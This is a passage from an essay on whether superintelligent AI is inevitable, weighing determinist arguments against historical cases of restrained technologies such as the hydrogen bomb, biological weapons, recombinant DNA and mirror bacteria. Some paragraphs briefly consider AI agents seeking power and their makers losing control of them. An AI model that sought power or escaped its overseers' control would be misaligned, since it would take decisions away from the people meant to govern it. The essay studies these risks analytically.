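Sutton could reply that humans differ only slightly from one another in intelligence and that a superintelligent agent would be much further ahead. That is fair, but the agent would still start without property or legal rights. If a company owned an agent far more capable than its directors, the agent's earnings would go to the shareholders. How long this lasted would depend on whether the agent sought power and whether the company could keep control of it. Power could also pass to AIs that never sought it, if managers and officials who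 left their decisions to AI did better than those who decided for themselves.

### What counts as succession

Sutton's conclusion is easier to reach because it includes augmented humans, whom he also called "AI-enabled". If that term covers anyone who relies heavily on AI, a minister who follows a language model's advice may already count as a successor. Sutton is claiming much more if he means only people with computers connected to their brains.

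Human mortality also supports the conclusion. Unless medicine changes a great deal, everyone alive today will die within about 120 years and so lose all their power. If their grandchildren use AI in most of what they do, power will have passed from present humans to augmented ones without anyone having taken it. Succession in this sense is close to inevitable, but no more alarming than literate generations replacing illiterate ones.

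Sutton accepts that succession can also turn out well or badly. It could mean that people live longer and think better, or that machines with no interest in people take everything people have. Even if some form of succession is inevitable, it does not follow that any particular form is, just as voters can still choose who wins an election that somebody is certain to win.

### Humanity as a stream

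Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, who founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work, defend a more sweeping determinism in *The future of AI is already written* (2025). They expect humanity to develop roughly the same technologies, in roughly the same order and way, whatever people choose. They compare humanity to a "roaring stream" running down into a valley, rather than to the ship's captain people imagine, who can choose a destination. In their comparison, barriers can delay the water but cannot keep it from the valley floor.

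They make a claim about the form AI will take as well as about what eventually happens. They think agents that can replace workers entirely will win out over tools that assist workers. They set no date and concede that bans and regulation can cause delay. They end by inviting software engineers to help "accelerate the inevitable", which would be pointless if the date were fixed.

Much of their case rests on what they call the tech tree, in which each invention depends on earlier ones. For example, nobody could make a telescope before people knew how to grind lenses. The economist Heilbroner (1967) had argued similarly in *Do Machines Make History?* that societies must develop the hand-mill before the steam-mill, and electricity before nuclear power. His evidence was that inventors often make the same discovery at about the same time, that technology advances without great leaps (nobody experimented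 with atomic power in 1700), and that scientists can predict its general direction some decades ahead.

Heilbroner explained the sequence by arguing that people can build something only when they know how and have the necessary materials, skills and supporting industries. Hero of Alexandria described a small steam engine in antiquity, but a useful one required large iron cylinders accurate enough to fit a piston. James Watt and Matthew Boulton still found these hard to make in the 18th century.

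These constraints show what has to come before an invention, but not that the invention has to follow. Building intercontinental missiles in silos required steel, concrete and explosives, but many countries had all three and never built any such missiles. Heilbroner claimed a fixed sequence only for societies interested in developing the technology of production, and he thought the direction of progress depends partly on what a society rewards. Manufacturing with interchangeable parts began in France and then independently in England, but it failed to become established in either country. It succeeded in the United States, where labour was expensive and the government supported it.

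Heilbroner also thought that technology seems to run by itself only under certain historical conditions, when market forces and science have started change but the institutions that could guide it are still rudimentary. He expected the problem to last until the public had far more control over technology than it did in 1967. In their essay, Barnett and colleagues treat the problem as permanent, whereas Heilbroner saw it as a stage that societies might leave.

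Their other historical evidence is that isolated civilisations develop in similar ways. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs had developed separately from the Spanish for over 10,000 years, yet both had irrigated farming, cities with street grids, currency, tax officials and monumental stone buildings. Barnett and colleagues compare this to the eyes of vertebrates and octopuses, which evolved similar camera-like structures separately.

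Despite their similarities, civilizations in the Americas and the Old World also differed. The Aztecs had wheels on small figurines but no carts, and they had no iron, which people in the Near East had been smelting for more than 2,500 years. The Incas governed a large empire with records kept on knotted cords instead of writing. Perhaps the Americas would have developed all of these things if left alone for long enough. If so, the comparison supports the claim that such developments happen eventually, but it also shows that their timing can vary by thousands of years.

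This is evidence against determinism, but it does not prove that people can choose the date. Geography or accident can change history without anyone being in control. For example, Aztec rulers did not choose Mexico's lack of horses or oxen to pull carts.

### Inventions made more than once

The best evidence that technological advances are inevitable comes from simultaneous invention. In 1886, Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently discovered the method still used to produce the world's aluminium. Hans von Ohain in Germany and Frank Whittle in Britain ran the first jet engines within about a month of each other in 1937. On 14 February 1876, lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly the same telephone at the same patent office. Barnett and colleagues report that Bell's was the fifth filing of the day and Gray's the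 thirty-ninth.

For a century, sociologists have collected cases in which more than one person independently made the same discovery or invention. Ogburn and Thomas (1922), in *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, listed 148. They argued that an invention is inevitable once its preconditions are in place, although nobody can know in advance what it will be. Kelly (2010) quotes their question "Given the railroad and electric motors, is not the electric railroad inevitable?" At least six men claimed to have invented the electric railroad. According to a passage by Brian Potter in (Roughly) Daily (2025), Robert Merton had found 261 cases by 1961 and concluded that discoveries made only once are the ones that need a special explanation.

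*How common is independent discovery?* points out that these lists show only that several people can have the same idea, because nobody compiled them by surveying all ideas. A list of 148 repeated inventions would look the same whether there were 200 inventions in all or 200,000. Such a list also cannot include inventions that were possible for centuries but that nobody thought of.

Even a complete survey would settle only part of the question. If Bell had died in 1875, people would still have had the telephone, because Gray was working on one too. Simultaneous invention is therefore good evidence that progress rarely depends on one inventor, but it doesn't show what would have happened if every inventor had stopped, or if every government had told them to. Hall and Héroult, for example, were both free to work on aluminium and could expect to profit from it.

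Merton's explanation allows for such influences. In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963), he wrote that discoveries become "virtually inevitable" when the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and enough investigators are paying attention to the problem. Knowledge and tools are hard to take away, but salaries, prizes and laws can shift investigators' attention to other problems.

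AI seems to fit the pattern so far. From Nvidia's revenue, Barnett and colleagues infer that enough computing power to train a model like GPT-4 first became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 only about two years later, in 2022. But that computing power was available because companies had paid for it, partly to do AI research, so some of the preconditions of an invention depend on people's decisions.

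### Competition as the mechanism

In "On Technological Determinism" (2015), the political scientist Allan Dafoe proposed economic and military competition as the force behind technological determinism. Groups differ in the technologies and institutions they adopt. Those whose choices make them richer or stronger tend to grow, conquer others or attract imitators, while the rest must adapt or lose their independence. Over time most surviving groups come to resemble one another, even if hardly anyone wanted that result. For example, after American warships arrived in 1853, Japan's leaders adopted Western weapons and industry within a few decades, largely because they feared colonization.

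Dafoe used this to reconcile determinists with the many scholars who think that social groups shape technology. Both can be right because they are looking at different scales. Someone who studies how one firm designed one machine will find people arguing, compromising and choosing, while someone who studies many states over several centuries will find that competition has removed many of the choices that put states at a disadvantage.

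His account gives Sutton's argument the support it most needs. If armies and companies that let AI make decisions defeat those that don't, power will tend to pass to AI whether or not any AI wants it. The account also explains why humanity's lack of a unified government matters, since a single government would have no rivals.

In *Technological Change and the International System*, Milner and Solstad argue that competition among states makes leaders more willing to speed up the adoption of new technology, because they fear attack or coercion by countries that have it. In two centuries of data, they found that countries adopted technology faster when power was less concentrated in a few states. This supports Dafoe's mechanism, but it also means that the pace depends on world politics. The technology they studied mostly came from abroad, and adopting existing technology is easier than inventing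 something for the first time.

Competition favours only what gives its adopters an advantage. A state that lost control of its superintelligent agents might gain nothing from building them and might lose everything. If leaders knew this in advance, competition would push them towards agents they could control. But they may not know it, and a leader who expects to lose anyway may take the risk. So competition can explain a race to build dangerous agents only when combined with an account of what the competitors believe.

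Competition also works more slowly than the comparison with gravity suggests. Conquest has eliminated very few states since 1945, and many inefficient ones have survived for decades. Companies fail much faster, but they operate under laws that states can change.

### Many actors and many years

In "The Future of Humanity" (2009), Bostrom proposes that, unless scientific and technological development effectively stops, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. He calls this general claim the technological completion conjecture. He notes that it could be false, because a capability might be possible but too difficult to reach even with endless effort, or people might continue research in general but never develop that one technology. The conjecture gives no dates and does not specify which technology will provide each capability.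 According to Fisher and Severini, Bostrom thinks that superintelligence is likely to be feasible and that present trends are likely to continue, but he does not think either is guaranteed.

Simple arithmetic shows why the conjecture is plausible. Suppose that *n* actors are trying to build a superintelligent agent, that each has a chance *p* of succeeding in any given year, and that their chances are independent. The probability that at least one succeeds within *T* years is

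1 − (1 − *p*)^(*nT*).

If ten actors each have an independent 2 per cent chance of succeeding in any given year, the probability that at least one succeeds within 20 years is 1 − 0.98²⁰⁰, or about 98 per cent. Any particular actor will probably fail in that time, since its chance of success is only about 33 per cent. Sutton's remark about "too many independent actors" amounts to this argument. If one of the ten gives up, the probability of at least one success falls only from 98.2 to 97.4 per cent.

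Suppose instead that there are only two actors, each with a 0.5 per cent chance of success a year, perhaps because an agreement has made the work rare and difficult. The probability that at least one succeeds is about 18 per cent within 20 years, 87 per cent within 200 and over 99.99 per cent within 1,000. A superintelligent agent is practically certain to arrive eventually in both cases, but the time needed for its arrival to become more likely than not rises from under four years with ten actors to about 70 with two. Most people who were adults when the agreement began would die without seeing such an agent.

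A person can therefore accept that superintelligence will arrive eventually and still think that nearly everything she cares about depends on what people decide. A seventy-year delay would allow time for a great deal of safety research, but in the meantime many people would die of diseases that a superintelligent agent could have cured.

Even eventual success depends on the yearly chance of success not shrinking too fast. The two actors together have about a 1 per cent chance in the first year. If that chance fell by a tenth every year, because the remaining problems got harder or enforcement got better, the yearly chances would add up to only 10 per cent (0.01 ÷ 0.1), and the probability that either actor ever succeeded would be lower still, however long they kept trying. An imperfect ban could therefore work indefinitely, but only if it kept improving.

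The calculation also assumes that the actors are independent, but real actors read the same papers, buy the same chips and may share the same mistakes. If all ten always succeeded or failed together, the probability within 20 years would be that of a single actor, 33 per cent instead of 98.

A more realistic kind of dependence comes from not knowing how hard the problem is. Suppose the problem is equally likely to be fairly easy, giving each actor a 3.9 per cent chance of success a year, or very hard, giving each a 0.1 per cent chance. The average is still 2 per cent, but the probability that at least one actor succeeds within 20 years is nearly 100 per cent if the problem is easy and 18 per cent if it is hard, or 59 per cent overall. If there is a 10 per cent chance that no actor can ever succeed, the total cannot exceed 90 per cent, however many actors or years there are.

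Dependence also makes restraint easier, because a single decision could slow all ten actors if they rely on one supplier of chips or answer to the same two governments, whereas independent actors would have to be stopped one at a time. If a joint decision cut each actor's yearly chance of success from 2 per cent to 0.2 per cent, the probability that at least one succeeds within 20 years would fall from 98 per cent to about 33 per cent. If only one actor gave up, that probability would fall by less than one percentage point.

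Dependence can also speed up progress. When one laboratory publishes a result, the others' chances rise, and when one appears to be ahead, the others may spend more to catch up. The percentages here are only illustrative, because nobody knows the real ones. They show that the number of actors can support a confident claim about a date only if we also know how hard the problem is and how closely the actors are connected.

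### Two replies

In *Water Above the Ocean*, a reply to Barnett and colleagues, Keller accepts a good deal of determinism. Keller thinks technology shapes societies profoundly, and gives the example of plough farming, which rewarded physical strength more than hoe farming did and so led to more patriarchal societies. This makes Keller worry about AI, because a government that does not need its citizens' work has less reason to treat them well, as is often the case in countries that depend on oil revenue.

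Keller then uses the image of the stream against the argument, pointing out that not all water is in the ocean. Some is in mountain lakes, and some ice has stayed frozen for over a million years. The Amish still live without much of modern technology, despite all the incentives to adopt it. Barnett and colleagues could accept most of this, since they allow for delay. The Amish also show only that a group can refuse a technology. They are weak evidence that the whole world can, because they have kept their way of life inside a country whose other inhabitants use modern technology and defend it with modern weapons.

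Keller's comparison with the British Empire is more convincing. Suppose the empire was bound to break up because it was too expensive for a small country to run. The United States still left by war, Canada and Australia left gradually and peacefully, and India's independence came with the displacement of millions of people and hundreds of thousands of deaths. It would have been absurd to tell an Indian politician in 1946 that nothing depended on her decisions because independence was inevitable. Keller adds that people who speed AI up leave society less time to prepare, so they should defend that choice on its merits rather than present themselves as "innocent agents of gravity". Keller also considers the harm from delay, including the deaths of children who will go without treatments that AI might have provided.

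Fisher and Severini, who wrote before the Mechanize essay appeared, reply to claims of inevitability in general. They argue that anyone who is sure that AI will transform society must also be sure that machines can be intelligent, that long-run patterns in history will continue, and that technology will keep growing exponentially. They consider such certainty closer to faith than to science. Their objection works well against confident predictions of when superintelligence will arrive, but less well against the claim that it will arrive eventually, because even slow and irregular progress could lead to it if it went on for long enough.

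They also argue that believing an outcome is inevitable can help bring it about. A company that thinks its rivals are certain to build superintelligent agents has a reason to build them first, and its efforts then convince the rivals that they were right to hurry. In the calculation, such beliefs could turn two cautious actors into ten eager ones, raising the probability within 20 years from 18 to 98 per cent without any change in what is technically possible.

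Something similar happened with the atomic bomb. Technology and Society's *Is the AI "Revolution" the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026) describes the letter that Albert Einstein signed in August 1939 to warn President Roosevelt that such bombs might be possible and that Germany had stopped selling uranium from Czechoslovak mines. The letter helped start the American project, which set out to build the bomb before Germany did. Physicists elsewhere would probably have worked out how to make a bomb eventually, but the United States had one by 1945 partly because it was racing Germany, which never made a sustained effort to build one.

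## Technologies that people have restrained, delayed or lost control of

Some attempts to stop a technology have failed within months, and others have lasted for decades. People who could not prevent a technology have sometimes delayed it or changed its form. The attempts differed in how much people stood to gain by going ahead, how many people or countries could have done so, and how likely anyone was to notice.

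### The hydrogen bomb

In October 1945, the physicist Edward Teller wrote to Enrico Fermi about the hydrogen bomb, which would be far more powerful than the bomb that destroyed Hiroshima. If it was possible, he wrote, "it is out of our powers to prevent it", and people could only delay it by some years. *In Any Light* (Galison and Bernstein, 1989), a history of the hydrogen bomb, quotes the letter at the start. Teller supported the bomb more consistently than anyone else.

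The question of whether to build a hydrogen bomb became urgent in August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb. An atomic bomb gets its energy by splitting heavy atoms. A hydrogen bomb uses an atomic bomb to fuse hydrogen, and because the fuel is cheap, designers can make the bomb as large as they can carry. On 30 October the General Advisory Committee (1949), a panel of scientists chaired by Oppenheimer that advised the US Atomic Energy Commission, recommended against a crash programme to build one. None of the eight members present supported the programme, although they gave a determined effort a better than even chance of success within five years.

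Six of the eight Atomic Energy Commission advisers who met in 1949 to consider the hydrogen bomb wanted the United States to promise unconditionally never to build it. The other two, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, wanted to invite other countries to join the promise. They argued that even without inspections the United States could probably detect a rival preparing for a test, and that it already had enough atomic bombs to retaliate.

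The hydrogen bomb's military advantage was smaller than the size of its explosion suggests. Lee DuBridge, one of the six, estimated that thirty atomic bombs could replace one hydrogen bomb against any realistic target, and that making one hydrogen bomb would take the materials and reactor time needed for eight atomic bombs. Allowing for other costs, he thought the hydrogen bomb was only two or three times cheaper for the same area of destruction. The Joint Chiefs of Staff supported it anyway, because they considered it "intolerable" for the Soviet Union to have such a bomb when the United States did not. Lewis Strauss, a member of the Atomic Energy Commission, asked his colleague Henry Smyth in writing whether the United States could accept not having the bomb if the Soviets could build it and might well try. Smyth wrote "I don't know", and asked whether they could accept the international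 situation they had helped to create.

President Truman approved the hydrogen bomb programme on 31 January 1950 at a meeting that lasted seven minutes. In his *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb* (Truman Library, 1950), he said that work would continue until there was a satisfactory plan for international control of atomic energy. In March he secretly ordered preparations for production, before anyone knew whether the bomb would work. By then, 68 per cent of Americans polled wanted to seek international control first, though more than three-fifths expected the attempt to fail. The United States tested its first hydrogen device in November 1952. The Soviet Union tested a smaller one of a different design in August 1953, and a bomb comparable to the American type in 1955.

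Teller was right that the hydrogen bomb would be built, but his claim that nobody could prevent it went untested because neither government tried. Galison and Bernstein call Truman's decision "virtually inevitable", but they attribute it to his own inclinations, his worries about Congress and public opinion, and his respect for his secretary of state, Dean Acheson.

It is hard to say whether restraint would have worked. Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet bomb, wrote in his memoirs that Soviet leaders would have seen an American halt as a trick or a sign of weakness. The physicist Herbert York, who had directed one of the two American weapons laboratories, argued in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* that the committee's advice had been basically correct. Both could be right, because the Soviet Union might have built the bomb whatever the United States did, and the United States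 might still have lost little by waiting.

### Kennedy's forecast

People have done better at limiting the number of countries with nuclear weapons. As a presidential candidate in 1960, John F. Kennedy warned that 10, 15 or 20 countries would be able to make them by the end of 1964, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *JFK on Nuclear Weapons and Non-Proliferation* (2003). Only five had them by then. As president, Kennedy said in *The President's News Conference* (1963) that he was haunted by the feeling that, "unless we are successful", there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 instead of four, and 15 or 20 by 1975. Today there are nine, with about 12,187 warheads between them, according to SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026). South Africa also built six bombs but dismantled them around 1990.

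The Non-Proliferation Treaty explains only part of the gap between the forecasts and the outcome. Kennedy's first forecast had already failed by 1964, four years before the treaty opened for signature, so he probably overestimated how fast the weapons would have spread without it. He made his second forecast as a warning while arguing for a ban on nuclear tests, and a forecast of that kind can turn out wrong because people acted on it.

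Many countries that could have built nuclear weapons have not done so, although these weapons offer strong protection against invasion. Sweden did years of preparatory work and then stopped. South Korea and Taiwan gave up secret programmes under American pressure. Germany and Japan have the necessary industry but rely on the United States to defend them, and for such allies American protection has partly replaced the need for their own bombs. Cheating on the Non-Proliferation Treaty was also fairly risky, because the reactors and enrichment plants needed to make the explosive material are hard to hide, and seismometers pick up underground tests. Inspectors have still missed a good deal, including much of Iraq's programme before the 1991 Gulf War. North Korea joined the treaty, announced in 2003 that it was leaving, and tested a bomb in 2006.

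This restraint has lasted for more than half a century, but countries have to keep working to maintain it. SIPRI notes that the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons expired in February 2026. In May, a conference to review the Non-Proliferation Treaty ended without an agreed document for the third time in a row.

### Biological weapons

Laboratories for biological weapons are much easier to hide than reactors. President Nixon ended the American programme in November 1969. He gave up little, since disease is slow and hard to aim and the United States had nuclear weapons. Germ weapons, however, might have given poorer countries a cheap way to threaten it. The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in April 1972, bans countries from developing, making or stockpiling biological weapons but includes no inspections.

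The Soviet Union helped to negotiate the Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly expanded its own weapons programme. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, a network of institutes that claimed to do civilian research, and the programme as a whole employed tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, most of whom lived or worked downwind. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected the laboratory but could not prove it. The West learned the scale of the programme only after one of its directors, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989.

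Ken Alibek, a deputy director of Biopreparat who later moved to the United States, wrote that he and his colleagues had believed the Americans were running a secret programme too. The lack of inspections hid Soviet cheating and also made it hard for honest countries to show that they were not cheating.

The convention has had some effect. No country is known to have used biological weapons on a large scale since the Second World War, and governments no longer boast of having them. It is unclear how much of this is due to the ban and how much to the weapons' drawbacks. When the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo sprayed anthrax from the roof of a Tokyo building in 1993, it used a harmless vaccine strain and nobody died. The ban has held partly because such weapons were not worth having, so it will be harder to keep if advances in biology make them easier to produce and control.

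### The pause on recombinant DNA

Biologists had some success in restraining themselves, at least for a short time. In the early 1970s, they learned to join DNA from one organism to DNA from another, producing what is called recombinant DNA. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put genes from a monkey tumour virus into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. He gave up the plan when colleagues pointed out that the bacteria might escape and spread cancer. About two years later, according to Time's *Doomsday*, other scientists were requesting plasmids, the small rings of DNA used to carry genes into bacteria, to do the kind of experiment Berg had given up.

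In July 1974 Paul Berg and his colleagues published a letter in *Science* that asked all researchers to postpone two kinds of experiment: those that would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and those that would insert DNA from animal viruses. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* reports that many scientists protested but everyone complied, and calls this the first voluntary moratorium in the history of science.

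In February 1975 about 150 scientists met at Asilomar in California and replaced the moratorium with precautions that increased with the danger. Researchers could do the safer experiments in ordinary laboratories, but riskier ones required sealed rooms and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory. The scientists agreed to keep postponing the most dangerous experiments. The US National Institutes of Health turned these principles into guidelines in June 1976, and relaxed them over the following years as experiments went ahead without causing the feared epidemics.

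Scientists had a considerable incentive to continue recombinant DNA experiments in 1974, but most of the rewards lay in the future. *Summary statement of the Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA molecules* (1975) states that the techniques had no practical application yet, but that there was every reason to expect significant ones. Few laboratories could do the work, and those that could depended on each other for materials, publication and good opinion. They were also giving up only some experiments, for a few months. The moratorium might well not have held if the scientists at Asilomar had tried to extend it for ten years.

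The guidelines affected how genetic engineering developed, although the pause did not prevent it. In 1978, scientists at Harvard and at Genentech, a small company in California, were competing to make human insulin in bacteria. The Harvard team used a natural human gene, which the rules treated as hazardous, and had to travel to a high-security military laboratory in England. Genentech's team used genes that chemists had built from scratch, to which the rules did not apply in the same way, and it won. Insulin from bacteria went on sale in 1982. A determinist may well be right that it was bound to arrive at around that time, but researchers had better containment when they did the experiments, which mattered to anyone worried about escaping bacteria.

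### Edited babies and mirror bacteria

In November 2018 He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose DNA he had edited when they were embryos. He had used CRISPR, a cheap tool for cutting DNA at a chosen point, to try to disable a gene that helps HIV enter cells. The girls can pass the changes on to their children. He made these changes even though leading scientists had agreed at an international summit in 2015 that it would be irresponsible to do so before researchers had settled the safety questions and society had broadly accepted the practice.

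The medical benefit of He's experiment was very small. The twins' father had HIV, but clinics can already prevent transmission from fathers by washing the sperm. Couples who carry the gene for a serious inherited disease can usually test their embryos and choose a healthy one, so most people who might want gene editing have an alternative. But any fertility clinic with a skilled biologist could attempt gene editing. He's experiment became known largely because he wanted it to, and a clinic that kept quiet might never attract attention.

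In December 2019 a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison, and China later made the practice a specific crime. In 2020 Françoise Baylis and colleagues surveyed 106 countries and found that 75 prohibited it. Since 2015 the US Congress has barred the federal drug regulator from considering applications for trials of it. Apart from the twins and a third child from He's experiment, no such births had come to light by the end of 2025. But in 2025 a start-up called Preventive said it had raised about 30 million dollars to study whether embryo editing could be made safe, and at least one other company announced similar plans. The same year, three organisations of gene and cell therapy researchers and companies called for a ten-year international moratorium.

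Scientists warned of the dangers of mirror life before anyone could create it. Many biological molecules can exist in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like a pair of gloves. All known organisms build their proteins from left-handed parts and their DNA from right-handed ones. A mirror bacterium would reverse both. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that such a bacterium might infect people, animals and plants while largely escaping their immune systems, which recognise invaders partly by the shape of their molecules. Viruses that normally kill bacteria would probably be unable to attack it. One of the 38, Kate Adamala, had been working towards a mirror cell and gave up the project.

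They thought building a mirror bacterium would take at least ten years, and they recommended that nobody try unless strong new evidence showed it to be safe. Some other scientists consider the danger exaggerated, because a mirror bacterium might find little it could digest. In 2025 researchers discussed the warning at a meeting marking fifty years since Asilomar and then at conferences in Paris and Manchester. Many agreed nobody should make a mirror bacterium, but they disagreed about where research should stop. Mirror proteins could make long-lasting drugs because the body's enzymes do not break them down. Chemists can make small ones without any mirror organism. A mirror ribosome, the machine that assembles proteins in a cell, would make large ones far more cheaply, but it would also be a major step towards a living mirror cell.

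So far this looks like the easiest kind of restraint. Nobody is close to making a mirror bacterium, most of the benefits are available in another way, and the bacteria would threaten their makers as much as anyone else. But the warning is less than two years old, and the restraint hasn't yet been tested, because nobody can make the bacteria.

### Giving up something valuable

A country that gives up a weapon it does not want shows little restraint, so AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* looks for cases where someone could expect to gain a lot from a technology but did not pursue it because of harms that would mainly fall on others. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* draws lessons from three such cases.

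In one form of geoengineering, aircraft would spray particles into the upper atmosphere to cool the planet. AI Impacts estimates that this could be worth 1 to 10 trillion dollars a year and cost only 1 to 10 billion, yet scientists and campaigners have prevented even small experiments. Italy banned nuclear power outright, and safety regulation made it about ten times more expensive to build in the United States. In human challenge trials, researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. Such trials might have brought covid vaccines forward by more than a month and saved many thousands of lives, but nobody ran one for a covid vaccine until several vaccines had approval.

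AI Impacts concludes that social norms can hold back even very valuable technologies, especially when regulators enforce them. Regulators are blamed if they approve something that goes wrong but get little credit if it goes well, so they tend to refuse approval. Scientists have the most influence while a field is new and small. Geoengineering research was nearly taboo until the editor of a leading climate journal broke the taboo, and the number of papers rose more than twentyfold within two years. Restraint can also reinforce itself. Nuclear plants at first became cheaper as builders gained experience, as solar panels have. After about 1970, builders made fewer plants and learned less, so nuclear power had more trouble competing with other sources.

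These cases count against the strong choice claim, but some of them also show that people can restrain a technology without having judged it well. AI Impacts thinks public support for present nuclear safety rules is "gravely mistaken", and the delay to vaccines probably led to deaths.

The estimates also add up the benefits to everybody, rather than the gains that would tempt a particular company or government. A vaccine maker would not have earned a trillion dollars by ending the pandemic a month sooner. AI Impacts calls this the biggest reason to doubt that its cases show strong resistance to temptation.

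The six attempts at restraint suggest that no single condition is enough. A hydrogen bomb test was easy to detect, but the United States and the Soviet Union both built the bomb because each feared that the other would. Biologists in 1974 could not reliably detect violations, but they complied because the pause was short and they depended on one another. Restraint has lasted longest when the people who could break it had another way to get most of what they wanted. Detecting violations seems to matter much more for long-lasting bans on things that some governments badly want, as the contrast between nuclear and biological weapons shows.

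### The determinist's replies

Barnett and colleagues, who compare humanity to a stream that nobody can divert for long, anticipate examples like these. They say that people can easily restrict nuclear power because coal, gas and hydroelectric dams do nearly the same job. They argue that the real test is a technology that offers a unique and overwhelming advantage, such as nuclear weapons, which many countries built despite international efforts to stop them.

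The point about substitutes fits most of the cases. It is also a substantial concession, because it means that whether people can restrain a technology depends partly on what else is available, which people can change, as the United States did when it offered to defend its allies. Nuclear weapons support the determinist only in part. The first country to build them did so within a few years of discovering that they might be possible, and eight others have them today. But most countries that could have built them never did, even though no conventional weapon is as powerful. They show that it is very hard to prevent a decisive weapon from being built, but much easier to limit how many governments have it.

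Barnett and colleagues also list restrictions that failed. Britain banned the export of industrial machinery in the early 19th century, but people smuggled the designs abroad. In the 1990s the United States tried to restrict strong encryption, and gave up within about five years as the software spread over the internet. In both cases, one country was trying to keep an advantage that others wanted. That is harder than getting countries to give up something that each of them fears, so these failures are weak evidence about whether a joint ban would work. They also show how hard it is to control anything that people can copy easily.

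Human cloning is the most difficult example for people who believe that technologies are inevitable. According to Karpf's *The myth of technological inevitability*, *WIRED* magazine regularly presented cloning between 1997 and 2002 as a future that everyone should get used to. Nobody has credibly claimed to have cloned a person since. Barnett and colleagues reply that cloning would take many decades to give a country any advantage, and that it has been feasible for only about one generation.

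One generation without a human clone is not much evidence that restraint will last. If the chance that somebody clones a person were 2 per cent each year, the chance of getting through 28 years without a clone would be 0.98²⁸, or about 57 per cent. Yet at that rate a clone would become more likely than not within 35 years. If the yearly chance were 10 per cent, the chance of 28 years without a clone would be only about 5 per cent. The record therefore makes a high yearly risk unlikely, but it is too short to show whether restraint will last or fail.

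People can also mistake technical difficulty for restraint. Nobody knows how to make mirror bacteria, so scientists' restraint only partly explains why none exist. The same is largely true of biological weapons that would spread as their makers intended.

The value of delaying a technology depends on how long the delay lasts and what people do with it. Scientists used a seven-month pause to agree at Asilomar on how to do recombinant DNA experiments more safely. A pause of the same length in the hydrogen bomb programme would probably have achieved very little without talks between the American and Soviet governments. No historical case can refute the objection that such delays only postpone a technology, because a technology that has not yet been developed could still be developed later.

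### Counting what never appeared

AI Impacts looked for cases of restraint, and Barnett and colleagues looked for failures of restraint, so it is unsurprising that each found some. The six cases, like the lists of simultaneous inventions, are not a random sample, so they cannot show how often attempts at restraint work.

Counting the missing cases could make restraint look either more or less successful. If scientists quietly drop a dangerous idea, as Berg did at first, they may leave no letter, treaty or court case for historians to find. But most technologies that never appeared were probably impossible, too expensive or of no interest to anyone, so their absence isn't enough to show restraint. And in countries that hide their weapons programmes, some apparent successes may be failures that nobody has discovered. Before Pasechnik defected, an optimist could have cited the Biological Weapons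 Convention as an example of successful disarmament.

A fairer test would start with forecasts written before the outcome was known. Researchers could take a list of technologies that experts in, for example, 1970 expected within fifty years, note which ones people tried to stop, and compare how many of the opposed and unopposed technologies arrived. Kennedy's forecast and the *WIRED* articles on cloning would both qualify for such a list, and both predicted more than happened. Two examples prove little, though, and forecasters often overestimate technologies that nobody opposes, such as flying cars.

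### How highly intelligent agents compare

Like nuclear weapons, the most capable AI systems currently require scarce components and large facilities to build. They need huge numbers of specialised chips, which few companies can make, and data centres that use as much electricity as a city. AI Impacts expects the lessons of nuclear power to apply better to powerful AI if it continues to need large facilities that are easy to track. But inspectors would have to know what the computers were doing as well as where they were. A reactor becomes recognisable early in its construction, whereas a data centre training an AI can look just like one updating a search engine.

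Highly intelligent agents are also like mirror bacteria in that makers who lost control of them would suffer along with everyone else. This gives makers a selfish reason for restraint that no government had with the hydrogen bomb, but only if they believe in the danger, and no disaster has yet settled whether it is real. AI Impacts notes that opponents of nuclear power still cite accidents such as Fukushima, so a serious AI accident might change opinion quickly, though it might also turn people against the wrong systems.

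In other respects AI is harder to restrain than the technologies in the six cases. The rewards are large and immediate, and the company that builds a better system can keep much of the money, which was not true of geoengineering or faster vaccines. Geoengineering was also easy to discourage because hardly anyone worked on it, while many people already have careers in AI. There is also no obvious line to draw. The explosion of a bomb, the birth of an edited child and the division of a mirror cell are distinct events, but AI systems become more capable gradually, and people may disagree for years about whether one has become superintelligent. Finally, anyone who obtains a finished model can copy it, which is not possible with a stock of enriched uranium.

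Less capable AI could be a partial substitute for superintelligent agents, much as atomic bombs were for the hydrogen bomb. A hospital that wants better diagnoses, for example, may not need a superintelligent agent. But atomic bombs did not satisfy the Joint Chiefs, because they worried that a rival might have something better. Substitutes are likely to work better for customers who want a particular service than for companies and armies that want to stay ahead.

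The most important difference between past technologies and superintelligent agents may be how many failures people can tolerate. AI Impacts points out that the risks of past technologies mostly grew with how much people built, so two nuclear power plants are about twice as dangerous as one. If a single superintelligent agent could endanger everyone, restraint as successful as that on nuclear power would not be enough. Limiting nuclear weapons to nine countries instead of twenty is a real achievement, but if nine countries had superintelligent agents that they could not control, the world might be no safer than if twenty did.

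## Whether designers can choose what kind of agent is built

Even if highly intelligent systems are inevitable, designers might still choose whether these systems act in the world or only answer questions, and what goals they pursue if they act. Barnett and colleagues call the choice between tools and agents a false one, because they expect agents to outcompete tools in the market. Other researchers think designers do have a choice but worry that competition would undo even a good choice.

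### Changing the order of inventions

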